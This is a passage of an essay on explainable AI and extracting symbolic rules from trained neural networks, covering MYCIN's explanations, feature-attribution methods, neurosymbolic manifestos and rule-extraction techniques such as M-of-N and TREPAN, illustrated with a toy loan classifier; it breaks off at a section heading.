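# Extracting verifiable symbolic knowledge from deep networks: the explainable-AI agenda and its critics

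## Neural networks, symbolic rules and the demand for explanation

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a widely used survey, defines an explainable system as one that gives a particular audience details or reasons that make its functioning clear or easy to understand. Some researchers in the field have the stricter goal of writing out what a neural network has learned in a formal language, such as rules, logic, decision trees or program code, which a person can read and a computer can reason with. Statements of that kind are called symbolic knowledge, and producing them from a trained network is called knowledge extraction.

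### What a trained network contains

A neural network is a long arithmetic formula with adjustable numbers. Its basic unit, the neuron, takes several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. One common function replaces any negative sum with zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. A deep network has many layers. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the network's outputs come close to the right answers on a large set of examples, so nobody chooses the final values by hand.

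A toy loan classifier, invented here for illustration, is small enough to print in full. It has three yes-or-no inputs, coded 1 for yes and 0 for no: whether the applicant has a steady job, whether the applicant has high debt, and whether the applicant missed a payment in the past year. Suppose that training has produced two neurons, A and B, between the inputs and the output:

A = 1.2 × job − 0.7 × debt − 0.4 × missed payment + 0.3

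B = 0.9 × job − 0.3 × debt − 0.8 × missed payment + 0.1

Negative results become zero. The network's score is A + B, and the bank lends when the score is above 1. Only eight kinds of applicant are possible.

| Steady job | High debt | Missed payment | A | B | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | no | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 | lend |
| yes | yes | no | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.5 | lend |
| yes | no | yes | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.3 | lend |
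| yes | yes | yes | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | refuse |
| no | no | no | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | refuse |
| no | yes | no | 0 | 0 | 0 | refuse |
| no | no | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | refuse |
| no | yes | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | refuse |

The whole network is open to inspection, but its weights do not explain its decisions. The weight of −0.7 on debt has no meaning by itself. Together with the other numbers, it reproduced the training examples, and a different set of numbers could have done so equally well. Only the last column shows the lending policy, which is to lend if the applicant has a steady job and does not have both high debt and a missed payment. This rule is symbolic knowledge, and it agrees with the network on all eight rows.

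Tabulating every case quickly becomes impractical, since thirty yes-or-no inputs already give more than a billion possible applicants. Modern networks also have millions of weights or far more. Emmert-Streib, Yli-Harja and Dehmer (2020), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, attribute the difficulty to nested, non-linear processing, which hides which input information a decision needs. Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano (2026), in *Symbols and Neurons*, a review of 273 studies on symbolic explanation, add that networks can rely on correlations that predict well but mean nothing to the people concerned. An explanation of such a network may sound plausible but miss the real cause of its outputs.

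### What MYCIN could show

Older AI systems did not have this problem, at least not in this form. An expert system is a program that stores specialist knowledge as explicit rules, mostly written with the help of human experts. The standard example is MYCIN, which a Stanford group began in 1972 to advise physicians on bacterial infections. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues print an English translation of one of its rules: if the organism's gram stain (a laboratory dye test) is negative and its shape is coccus (round), there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that it is Neisseria.

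MYCIN worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying the organism, to the rules that could settle it, and then to the facts those rules needed. It recorded each goal, each rule tried, whether the rule succeeded and, if not, which condition failed. Its makers called this record the history tree, and MYCIN used it to produce explanations. In a consultation that Scott and colleagues reproduce, MYCIN's fifteenth question was whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. The physician typed WHY. MYCIN displayed the rule in use, number 037, and separated the three conditions already established from the one still open. If the infection had not come from the hospital, the rule would point to a particular family of bacteria. A second WHY displayed the larger goal that this finding served and the rule connecting the two. Typing HOW showed the basis for facts already established. One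 rested on Rule 027, and another on the physician's answer to question 11.

The explanation here was the computation itself, translated into English. A physician who disagreed could find the faulty rule or fact and object to it. The computer scientist Anthony Gorry had called for this in a 1973 essay, arguing that experts must be able to identify the steps and facts in a deduction so that they can correct them. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the MYCIN group's account of this work, quotes his essay. The group later surveyed 200 physicians, who ranked good explanations as the most important requirement for a computer consultant.

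MYCIN could display a rule but could not justify it, because its rules did not include the medical mechanisms that made them true. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* traces this to the way the rules compress underlying models of disease, which the program did not contain. The group found the gap especially damaging in teaching, where a student does not already know why a rule holds. Gunning and Aha (2019) write in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that the early symbolic systems were too brittle for the real world, and that a summary of a system's inner workings often failed to give users the understanding they needed.

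### Terms for describing explanations

MYCIN had a named item for every concept it used. d'Avila Garcez and Lamb (2020), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, call this a localist representation, in which each relevant concept has its own identifier. In a distributed representation, a concept is a pattern of continuous values, usually spread over many neurons. For example, the written loan policy contains the condition "both high debt and a missed payment", but no neuron in the loan network corresponds to it. Debt and missed payments each lower both A and B by different amounts, and the combination appears only as a pair of low values. The network's inputs are localist because each has a plain meaning. An image classifier's inputs are pixels, which have no such meaning individually.

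Explanations also differ in how much they cover. A global explanation, such as the written lending policy, accounts for the model's whole behaviour, while a local explanation accounts for one output. Suppose the bank refuses Dana, an applicant with a steady job, high debt and a missed payment. "Refused because of high debt together with a missed payment" is a local explanation, and it can be symbolic too. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) describes a shift from global to local explanation. Researchers used to call a model interpretable if they could briefly summarise its overall behaviour, whereas newer methods summarise a complex model only around a single prediction.

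Both explanations of the loan network are post-hoc, meaning that they are produced after training and describe a model that nobody designed to be readable. The alternative is to train a readable model from the start, such as a short decision tree. Unlike MYCIN's explanations, a post-hoc explanation is separate from the model it describes, so it can misrepresent that model. Researchers measure how well the two match by fidelity, the share of inputs on which they give the same output.

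### Explanation returns as a research field

These concerns received less attention for a while because neural networks worked so well. In 2012 a deep network won the ImageNet image-recognition contest with an error rate of 16.4 percent, against 26.1 percent for the runner-up. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) said that there was still little insight into how such networks achieved their results, and that designers therefore had to improve them by trial and error.

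The wider revival came a few years later. Stan and colleagues date it to three events. In 2016 the European Union adopted the GDPR, a data protection law that many read as giving people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, formulated a research programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021, according to a retrospective by Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021). The first workshop on XAI took place in 2017 at IJCAI, a major AI conference.

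The DARPA programme funded eleven teams to build explainable systems and a twelfth to study the psychology of explanation. Its intended user was someone like an intelligence analyst, who has to decide whether to pursue an algorithm's recommendation. Gunning and Aha list questions such a user should be able to answer, including why the system did what it did, why it did not do something else, when it will fail, and how to correct an error. In DARPA's view, teams could make this possible by modifying deep networks to learn more explainable features, training models with a more readable structure, or treating any model as a black box and experimenting on it to infer an approximate explanation.

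DARPA planned to judge success by how explanations affected users. Its experiments would compare people who used a system with full explanations, partial explanations or none, and measure their satisfaction, understanding of the system, task performance and whether they trusted the system appropriately. Gunning and Aha argue that no automatic measure could replace these experiments. This standard is reasonable for a tool that people have to work with, but it does not require an explanation to be written in a formal language or to be provably true of the model.

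### Scoring the inputs

The methods that became popular in these years mostly explain an output by giving each input feature a number.

A saliency map scores every pixel of an image by how strongly a small change in that pixel would change the network's score for a given class. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) compute the map as a derivative, in a single backward pass through the network. The maps carry real information about where objects are, since the three researchers used them to locate objects in a 2013 competition with a network trained only on image labels. Their error rate was 46.4 percent, compared with 29.9 percent for the winner, whose training used object positions.

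LIME explains a prediction with a short list of features, each with a positive or negative weight. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) illustrates this with a model that predicts flu, where sneezing and headache count towards the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue counts against it. To get the weights, LIME makes many altered copies of the case by removing features at random, and runs the model on each. It then fits a weighted sum to the results, giving more influence to copies closer to the original, and uses the weights from that sum as the explanation.

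SHAP also outputs one number per feature, and these numbers add up to the difference between the model's average prediction and its prediction for the case at hand. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) borrows the calculation from game theory, where Shapley values divide a joint payoff among players. SHAP reveals the features one at a time, measures how each changes the expected prediction, and averages these changes over every possible order. Order matters when features interact. If all eight kinds of applicant are equally common, the loan network's average score is 0.76. Learning first that Dana has high debt lowers the expected score by 0.29, but learning it last lowers the score by 0.45. Averaged over all six orders, debt gets −0.36, the missed payment −0.44 and the steady job +0.44, which takes the score from 0.76 to Dana's 0.40. Lundberg and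 Lee prove that, among explanations that add up feature contributions, this is the only one with three properties. The contributions sum to the model's output, missing features get zero, and if a change to the model raises or preserves a feature's effect in every combination, that feature's number does not fall. Exact calculation takes a lot of computation for large models, so SHAP relies on approximations, some of which assume that the features are independent.

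These methods can be very useful. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a text classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94 percent accuracy on held-out data. A simple list of words from LIME was enough to show that this figure was not to be trusted, because the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class.

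Such a list does not provide a reason that anyone can check. Suppose Dana wants to know whether paying off the debt would help. Without the debt, the network's score for Dana is 1.3, above the threshold of 1, and the bank would lend. Undoing the debt's SHAP contribution of −0.36 gives a score of only 0.76, which wrongly suggests that the bank would still refuse. The same mistake happens with the missed payment. SHAP's calculations are correct, but its values are averages over orderings, not predictions about a changed application. No outcome for Dana next year, or for anyone else, could therefore prove them wrong. The rule "high debt and a missed payment together lead to refusal" can be tested, because a single applicant with both who got a loan would prove it false.

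The complaint does not fully apply to LIME, because its weighted sum does make predictions about nearby cases. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that no faithful sum may exist if the model is highly non-linear even close to the case being explained, and they propose estimating the sum's faithfulness and showing it to the user. d'Avila Garcez and Lamb object that many recent methods have dropped fidelity as a measure of quality, so an apparently excellent explanation can be "simply wrong" about the model. They want a trace like MYCIN's, which gives a proof history showing why an outcome followed, whereas a network has only activity spreading from layer to layer. In *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?*, Doran, Schulz and Besold (2017) had already reserved "truly explainable" for systems that produce their explanations by automated reasoning, rather than leaving a person to work out the reason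 from the features.

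## What the manifestos ask for and how they argue

The case for symbolic explanation comes largely from position papers, which argue for a research programme and mostly report no new experiments. They all call for giving people explanations in symbols, but differ on where the symbols should come from. The source matters because symbols that people supply from outside the network may reveal nothing about what it has learned.

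### Reasons supplied from outside

Doran and colleagues searched the proceedings of AI and cognitive science conferences from 2007 to 2016 for terms such as "explain". They found that some researchers used these terms for how a system works, and others for how a particular input led to its output. They therefore separated interpretable systems, whose mathematics a user can follow, from comprehensible ones, which output symbols that help a user relate input to output. The symbols are usually words but can be pictures. Their example is a doctor, who tells a patient which test results mattered but can take a colleague through the technical steps of the diagnosis. A comprehensible system can still be closed to inspection, and *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) calls such a system a "communicating black box".

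In both cases the user still has to do the reasoning. If a classifier labels a photograph "factory" and lists the machines it detected, the user has to add that such machines usually stand in factories, and users with different background knowledge may come up with different reasons. Doran and colleagues want the system to do this reasoning itself, by adding a knowledge base, which stores facts about how concepts are related, and a reasoning engine, which draws logical conclusions from those facts. The engine would derive "factory" from the machines, and the derivation would be the explanation.

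People supply the knowledge base, so the engine would still produce the derivation about machines even if the network had recognised the photograph by its grey lighting. Bennetot, Laurent and colleagues (2019) support the general idea but raise this objection in *Towards Explainable Neural-Symbolic Visual Reasoning*. They argue that an explanation from an outside knowledge base describes what the network should have learned, not what it did learn. Such an explanation can still expose errors when the engine and the network disagree, but when they agree, it won't reveal that the network used the wrong reason.

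Measuring fidelity does not solve this problem. *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020), a survey, considers Doran and colleagues' distinction unnecessary in practice because hidden workings limit how accurately an explanation can describe a model, and fidelity captures this limit. But if fidelity measures only whether outputs match, the factory derivation receives a perfect score.

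Bennetot and colleagues would instead extract rules from one trained network and use them to constrain the training of another. Their worked example, which is more modest, is an image captioner that might write "senior" whenever a park bench is in view. The knowledge base is a list of words that occur in similar contexts, such as "man", "boy" and "senior", which they would compute from word similarities. The list identifies words that the captioner may confuse, but it contains no rule that the captioner follows. They left testing to future work.

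Futia and Vetrò (2020), in *On the Integration of Knowledge Graphs into Deep Learning Models*, want researchers to attach outside symbols to a network more directly, by matching its inputs, internal neurons and outputs to entries in a knowledge graph. A knowledge graph is a web of named things and their relationships, often based on concepts that experts in a field have defined. The matching would explain the network only if its parts really correspond to the names. Futia and Vetrò also point out that training on the same data can produce several equally accurate networks with different internal paths, so the explanation may change from one network to the next.

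### Extraction as decompiling

d'Avila Garcez and Lamb want the symbols to come out of the network itself, and they compare this to decompiling software. Programmers write source code, which a compiler translates into low-level instructions for a machine. A decompiler works in the opposite direction. For a neural network, compiling means putting existing knowledge in, either by setting the starting weights or by adding a penalty during training for breaking a rule. Decompiling means extracting a symbolic description afterwards. Repeating the two gives what they call the neurosymbolic cycle, in which extracted knowledge guides further training.

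The comparison shows why one system might need two descriptions. Java programs, for example, exist as bytecode, which is efficient to run, and as source code, which people can maintain and check. The comparison is less helpful as a reason to expect extraction to succeed. A decompiler normally works on instructions compiled from source code, so a readable program once existed. Nobody wrote source code for a trained network, and there may be no short program that does the same thing. The loan network had a one-sentence equivalent, but it had only three inputs.

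d'Avila Garcez and Lamb are open about this difficulty. The main problem in XAI, in their view, is to extract knowledge efficiently that is compact and yet correct and complete. They accept that a large knowledge base may be no easier to understand than a large network. Random forests illustrate the point. These models combine many decision trees, each of which a person could read as logic, and yet people struggle to follow the whole.

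The manifestos' fallback is local explanation. Even if a bank's rule base had ten thousand rules, the bank might have refused Dana, an applicant with high debt and a missed payment, because of only two of them. She could read those two without reading the rest.

They also prefer proof that the extracted rules are true of the network, known as soundness, to a measured fidelity score. Proving soundness usually has exponential complexity, so the work can multiply with each added input. In practice a fidelity score may be all that is available. Their first challenge for the field is to find an extraction method for very large networks that is provably sound and efficient and explains the entire model. Other researchers make proof their central demand. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev call for formally proved explanations, and Tegmark and Omohundro call for verified programs.

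Mileo (2023), in *Towards a Neuro-Symbolic Cycle for Human-centered Explainability*, adapts the cycle to high-stakes decisions, with medical imaging as the main example. It has five phases:

1. Extract knowledge from a trained network.
2. Validate it against common sense and medical knowledge.
3. Generate explanations for experts.
4. Translate the experts' feedback into changes to the extracted knowledge.
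5. Inject some of the result into an untrained network.

In one of Mileo's cases, a model for diagnosing pneumonia had picked up on the word "portable" in chest X-rays, which indicates the type of X-ray machine and has nothing to do with the patient's lungs. Ideally, the cycle would extract a rule connecting the word to the diagnosis, a radiologist would delete the rule, and the next network would train without relying on the word.

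The order of the phases could prevent this. Mileo wants the extracted knowledge reconciled with outside knowledge before the system generates explanations from it. If reconciliation removes the "portable" rule, the radiologist gets a sensible explanation that does not match the current network, which still relies on the label. Validation would have to flag such rules and leave them in place until someone had seen them.

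Mileo presents the foundations of the cycle as assumptions or hypotheses and does not test them in the paper. One is that graphs and probabilistic rules, which hold with a stated probability, are the best way to connect a network's internal activity with human knowledge. Another is that injecting knowledge into any layer can produce explainable, robust and accurate models. Mileo also assumes that involving experts improves the system and people's trust in it.

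### Symbols as an interface

In *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm* (2021), Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues argue that an AI system should be able to explain its decisions and take advice in terms its users already understand, whatever it computes with. They leave open whether intelligence needs symbols at all. Futia and Vetrò had also called symbols a lingua franca, but they wanted to link the symbols to parts of the network.

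Kambhampati and colleagues contrast symbolic communication with the exchange of raw signals, such as highlighted image regions, videos or recorded movements. They argue that interpreting these signals takes too much mental work when a task involves many steps and explicit knowledge, and suggest that this burden may be why humans evolved symbolic language. They want to add a symbolic channel while keeping pictures and demonstrations.

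The symbols must be ones that people already use. A system may develop its own abstractions because they make its computations more efficient, but Kambhampati and colleagues see little reason to expect these to match human concepts. So they start with a vocabulary that people supply and train a separate classifier to detect each concept in the data.

Their group's Blackbox project shows how this could work. A user asks why the system chose its plan instead of the one the user expected. The program samples the opaque model to learn parts of a small symbolic model, including an action's preconditions and cost. The explanation might be that the expected plan contains an action whose preconditions would not hold at that point. The program attaches a degree of uncertainty to its explanation, since the concept classifiers make mistakes and the samples may be too few. If it finds no explanation,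 the vocabulary may lack a concept, and the program can ask the user to supply one.

A post-hoc approximation in human terms is much easier to achieve than a decompiled network. It can answer a user's question about a plan without describing how the network arrived at that plan.

### The shared argument

No single text contains the whole case, but together they support an argument with these premises:

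1. People need reasons they can check when a decision has serious consequences.
2. A logical trace, which lists the steps from facts to conclusion, shows why an outcome followed.
3. Rules with variables reach beyond the training data.
4. A formal language is less ambiguous than a natural language.
5. Symbols let people correct the model.

The conclusion is that researchers should express what a network has learned in symbolic form.

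Supporters of symbolic explanation mostly assume that checkable reasons are needed. Doran and colleagues ask whether anyone accountable for a machine's decision would trust it blindly, and they expect the answer to be no. The pneumonia case shows that serious errors can go unnoticed, but reasons are not the only way to find them. Testing the model on X-rays from other hospitals might have worked too. Supporters also allow exceptions. Bennetot and colleagues say that an explanation is not always necessary if people have already studied and evaluated a model extensively, and d'Avila Garcez and Lamb think that some patients may be happy with a diagnosis alone.

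d'Avila Garcez and Lamb also have a better argument for the need, which concerns control. A system that sifts huge amounts of data decides what its human supervisor gets to see. Supervisors who cannot question it will feel less and less able to overrule it, so they are in charge only on paper.

The advocates differ on the value of a logical trace. d'Avila Garcez and Lamb say it shows why an outcome followed, while Doran and colleagues say rules show only how a system reached a decision, not why. Each view is right about a different question. The rule that high debt and a missed payment lead to refusal explains why the bank refused Dana and not a neighbour without debts. It does not explain why that combination should matter to a bank, and MYCIN's rules had the same gap. A trace through extracted rules also explains the network's decision only as well as those rules match the network.

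The premise about variables has the most detailed support. The loan rule mentions three fixed conditions, while a rule with variables can apply to any number of things, as in "if X is a parent of Y, and Y is an ancestor of Z, then X is an ancestor of Z". Together with the rule that parents are ancestors, it covers family trees of any length, even if the training examples stopped at three generations. d'Avila Garcez and Lamb give the simpler example of a network that has learned to copy its input, which is the function f(x) = x. Once someone has written down the formula, it works for every number.

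But the network may not work for every number. Suppose that it trained on numbers from 0 to 100 and outputs 870 when given 1,000. The formula then copies numbers better than the network does, but it doesn't describe the network correctly. A rule's ability to extrapolate is therefore a good reason to use it in place of the network, and d'Avila Garcez and Lamb acknowledge that one could then call the network superfluous. But that ability is not a reason to think the rule explains the network, and as an explanation the rule could easily mislead outside the training data. They also note that a learner would in theory have to see every case to establish a rule about all cases, but in practice it settles on a rule sooner and may later have to revise it.

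None of these manifestos argues that formal language is less ambiguous than natural language. Kambhampati and colleagues compare symbols with raw signals, and an ordinary English sentence would pass their test. Doran and colleagues accept words and even pictures as symbols. d'Avila Garcez and Lamb call logic the most adequate representation for analysing computational systems but do not compare its ambiguity with that of English.

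The premise is defensible up to a point, because a logical formula can remove ambiguity from an English sentence. "The bank refuses applicants with high debt or a missed payment and no steady job" could mean that the bank refuses people without a steady job if they have either problem, which is true of the loan network. It could also mean that high debt is enough for refusal, which is false, since the network lends to applicants with a steady job, high debt and no missed payment. Brackets in a formula show which reading is meant, but they do not define high debt. Kambhampati and colleagues expect any learned link between a concept and the data to be "noisy at best", and writing the concept in logic does not remove the noise.

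This undefended premise has become more important since most of these texts appeared, because language models can now generate explanations of their outputs in fluent English. Stan and colleagues list verifying such rationales among the field's open problems. If English explanations are good enough, English can serve as the common language Kambhampati and colleagues want, and no formal logic is needed. The case for a formal language then depends on its precision and on whether a machine can check explanations written in it.

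Kambhampati and colleagues describe a working example of correction, their group's EXPAND system, in which a person helps train an agent that learns from images by trial and error. The person says whether an action was good or bad and labels the objects that mattered. An object detector then turns those labels into regions of the image, so the person doesn't have to mark them by hand. EXPAND uses symbols to pass advice from the person to the agent, not to extract knowledge from the network.

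Correcting a network through extracted rules is harder, because the rules must describe the network accurately and retraining must then change its behaviour as intended. Mileo treats the benefits of injecting rules in this way as a hypothesis, while Wagner and Garcez base an alignment proposal on the technique.

d'Avila Garcez and Lamb argue for one particular use, which is finding discrimination. Many companies have removed protected variables such as gender and race from their data as a precaution. Other variables can stand in for them, so the bias may survive while becoming harder to see. Extracted rules could bring it back into view. This is plausible, provided that the extraction picks up the substitute variables and that someone recognises them for what they are.

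The five premises do not lead directly to extraction, because a readable model trained from the start could satisfy all of them. The argument also needs a reason to begin with a neural network. D'Avila Garcez and Lamb argue that the success of deep learning indicates that distributed representations are better suited to learning than localist ones. But Mileo, citing the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, notes that readable models are not necessarily less accurate. Where Rudin is right, there is little need to extract rules from a network, because people could use the readable model instead.

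### A broader agenda for explainable AI

Symbols have a much smaller place in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (Longo, Brcic and colleagues, 2023), a manifesto for the whole field by nineteen authors from computer science, philosophy, law and other disciplines. It describes 27 open problems in nine categories, none of which is about symbolic knowledge. The categories include explaining new types of AI, evaluating explanations, clarifying terms and improving the social impact of XAI.

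Symbolic ideas come up in at least four of the 27 problems, mainly as possible remedies. For example, Longo and colleagues suggest adding explicit knowledge and reasoning to explanations to make them easier to understand. They are more critical of existing work that combines networks with human concepts. They write that its demonstrations are narrow and assume that someone already knows which concepts matter for the task.

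Longo and colleagues discuss rule extraction briefly in their review of progress. They say that researchers still largely ignore rule-based methods when interpretability is the priority, possibly because the resulting rules cover too few cases or are too unspecific. Limiting the complexity of an extracted decision tree while keeping it accurate remains an open problem. For large language models, they call mechanistic interpretability promising. It tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside a trained network, though they note that its successes so far were on small models and toy problems.

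They worry that advanced systems might use concepts that are impossible to convey to people, in which case explanations in familiar terms would sound right but not match reality. This worry counts against every manifesto that relies on human vocabulary. Kambhampati and colleagues foresee a milder version of the problem and suggest that the system could teach people new concepts, as tutoring software does. Longo and colleagues doubt that shared new concepts would be enough, since people and machines store and process information differently. They suggest, among other things, insisting on explanations that evidence could prove false, as it could the loan rule.

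### What researchers have built

The review by Stan and colleagues lets readers compare these demands with the research that followed. It covers 273 studies from January 2017 to June 2025 and sorts them by how symbols enter the system. Besides extraction, it includes injection, which puts human knowledge into a network before or during training, and hybrid systems, whose symbolic parts help make the decision. In one kind of hybrid, a network identifies the objects in an image and a logic program reasons about them.

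| Approach | 2017–2019 | 2020–2022 | 2023–June 2025 | Total | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 7 | 37 | 35 | 79 | 29% |
| Injection | 11 | 18 | 42 | 71 | 26% |
| Hybrid | 8 | 46 | 69 | 123 | 45% |

Stan and colleagues conclude that extraction has reached a plateau while the other approaches have accelerated. Extraction studies rose from about 1.0 a month to 1.2 in the last period, which was six months shorter than the one before. Their share of the studies still fell from 37 to 24 percent, because the monthly rate nearly tripled for injection and nearly doubled for hybrids.

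These figures come from a sample of papers. Stan and colleagues considered only English-language work from highly ranked journals and conferences. A program then picked 535 representative papers out of 3,749, favouring variety within each topic, and most of the final 273 came from those 535. The researchers found no sign that the program favoured particular years. Small differences between the totals mean little, but the growth of injection and hybrids is large enough to take seriously.

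Stan and colleagues interpret the change as a move from explaining black boxes to building systems that are explainable by design. Researchers have taken up the manifestos' general call to combine networks with symbols, but most of the studies do not attempt the decompiling that d'Avila Garcez and Lamb described. A hybrid system can accurately display the steps of its symbolic part, but the neural part that supplies the symbols may still need explaining.

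A project at Penn State University has this structure. According to Penn State's *Researchers building manufacturing AI that can explain reasoning to engineers*, published in November 2026, the project has funding from the Genesis Mission, a US Department of Energy programme that uses AI to speed up science. Its two case studies are weld inspection at a Pennsylvania manufacturer and rebalancing an assembly line with General Motors. For the welds, students are training neural networks to spot defects such as cracks and porosity (small holes in the metal). They are also building a knowledge graph from welding rules and standards. If a network detects porosity, the system will use the graph to find a likely cause, such as moving the electrode too fast, and suggest an adjustment for the welder to check.

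The project supplies knowledge rather than extracting it from the network. Its explanations will be about the weld, which is probably what a welder wants, and engineers will be able to add rules as they learn them. But the explanations will not show why the network reported porosity. If the network misclassifies a reflection as a hole, the graph will still give a plausible cause for the nonexistent defect.

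## How rules are extracted from a trained network

*Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* (Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues, 2024) reviews 132 methods for extracting rules from a network. A widely used classification, proposed by Robert Andrews, Joachim Diederich and Alan Tickle in 1995, sorts such methods into three families. Decompositional methods derive rules from the network's weights or the outputs of individual neurons. Pedagogical methods learn rules only from the network's inputs and outputs. Eclectic methods combine the two.

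### From weights to a count

One early method converts a neuron's weights into an M-of-N rule, which holds when at least M of N listed conditions are true. Towell and Shavlik (*Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, 1993) designed it for neurons that output nearly 1 if their weighted inputs add up to more than a threshold, and nearly 0 otherwise. Neurons A and B in the loan network would not qualify, because their outputs take many values between 0 and 1.5.

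A hypothetical neuron has six yes-or-no inputs and marks a loan application as risky when their weighted sum is more than 5.

| Input | Weight | Weight after averaging |
|---|---|---|
| High debt | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| Past bankruptcy | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Missed payment | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Recent change of address | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Short credit history | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Several recent applications | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The method has six steps:

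1. Group similar weights. Here there are two groups, one around 3 and one around 0.3.
2. Replace each weight with its group's average.
3. Drop groups that make no difference. The three weak inputs add 0.9 at most. One strong input plus all the weak ones comes to 3.9, which is below 5, and two strong inputs reach 6 without any help. The weak group can therefore go. The method also drops a group if removing it never changes the neuron's output on the training examples.
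4. Retrain the thresholds with the weights fixed, to repair errors from the earlier steps. This neuron needs no repair.
5. Write the result as a rule: the application is risky if 3.0 times the number of true conditions is more than 5.
6. Simplify. Two true conditions are enough and one is not, so the application is risky if at least two of high debt, past bankruptcy and a missed payment are true.

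The finished rule agrees with the original neuron on all 64 combinations of inputs.

Earlier methods searched for every set of inputs sufficient to exceed the threshold and wrote a separate rule for each set. That would give only three rules here, but a neuron that needs any five of ten equally weighted inputs would require 252. Towell and Shavlik compared the two approaches on networks that recognise promoters, the short stretches of DNA where a cell begins to read a gene. They had 106 DNA sequences, half of them promoters, and a set of rules from the biological literature that identified none of the promoters. They built these rules into a network, trained it on examples and extracted the corrected rules.

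The older approach produced an average of 322 rules, which matched the network on 87 percent of the training examples. M-of-N rules matched the network on 99 percent. On new sequences, the M-of-N rules were about as accurate as the network, with no statistically significant difference. The M-of-N method extracted nine rules from a network with about 3,000 connections that was trained on all the sequences.

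Five of those nine rules still contained decimal weights. One awards 3.8 points for each match with one DNA pattern and 3.0 for each match with another, subtracts 3.0 for each match with a third, and requires a total above 10. Towell and Shavlik themselves call the rules "somewhat murky". The rules detect promoters well but are a poor guide to the network's mistakes, because they reproduced its correct answers much more reliably than its errors. On the few training examples that the network got wrong, they gave the same wrong answer only 10 percent of the time.

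The method also depends on how the network was built. Towell and Shavlik built theirs from existing rules, so its hidden neurons (those between the inputs and the output) had names from the start, such as "minus10" for a particular region of DNA. The method assumes that training leaves the meanings of these neurons mostly unchanged. An ordinary network starts from random weights, so an extracted rule might refer to "neuron 17" without anyone knowing what that neuron represents.

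### Learning from the network's answers

A pedagogical method avoids this problem because its rules refer only to inputs and outputs. TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik introduced in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, represents a network as a decision tree, a branching series of questions that ends in a classification.

Standard programs for growing decision trees run short of data, since each question divides the examples into smaller groups. The last questions may rest on only a handful. TREPAN can make as many new examples as it needs by inventing inputs and running the network on them. It works as follows:

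1. Label the training examples with the network's answers, in place of the true ones.
2. Find the branch where a new question could improve fidelity most. TREPAN multiplies the share of inputs that reach each branch by the share of those on which the tree and the network disagree.
3. Generate more inputs that satisfy every condition on the way to that branch, and label them with the network. In the experiments, TREPAN considered at least 1,000 examples before choosing a question.
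4. Choose the single condition that best separates the classes, then try to improve it by adding further conditions to make an M-of-N question.
5. End a branch when almost all its examples belong to one class, and stop altogether when the tree reaches a size limit.

Suppose the first question about the loan network is whether the applicant has a steady job. The network rejects everyone without one, so that branch ends. TREPAN then generates more applicants with steady jobs. An M-of-N question, whether at least one of "no high debt" and "no missed payment" is true, perfectly separates the applicants the network approves from those it rejects. A question about debt alone would leave a mixture, because the network approves some applicants with high debt and rejects others. The job question and the M-of-N question together reproduce the whole lending policy.

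Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on networks with at most one hidden layer of up to 40 neurons. They limited each tree to 15 questions and compared it with one that C4.5, a standard decision-tree program, had learned directly from the data.

| Task | Examples | Network accuracy | Ordinary tree accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 303 | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
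| Promoters | 468 | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 20,000 | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional voting | 435 | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

TREPAN's trees were less accurate than the networks but more accurate than the ordinary trees, although the advantage over ordinary trees was not statistically significant for promoters. TREPAN's trees were also smaller, using an average of 10 questions on protein-coding DNA compared with 155 for C4.5. Training a network first can therefore help even someone who only wants a good decision tree.

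The promoter result shows why accuracy is not enough if the aim is to describe the network. The tree was only three percentage points less accurate than the network, but the two disagreed on 14 percent of the test sequences. With two classes, exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree, so the tree was right and the network wrong on about 6 percent of the sequences, and the reverse was true on about 9 percent.

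TREPAN works with any classifier, since it needs only the classifier's answers. But it generates inputs by choosing the value of each feature separately, so it may produce implausible cases, such as a 19-year-old applicant with thirty years of employment. It also reveals nothing about how the network reaches its answers, so it can't distinguish between two networks that compute identical answers in entirely different ways.

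Eclectic methods use both a network's weights and its responses to examples. The M-of-N method is arguably eclectic, because it reads the weights but also runs training examples through the network to decide which groups of weights to drop and where to set the thresholds. *DeepRED* (Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen, 2016) classes it as eclectic, along with FERNN, which focuses on identifying the relevant inputs and hidden neurons.

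### Rules with a guarantee

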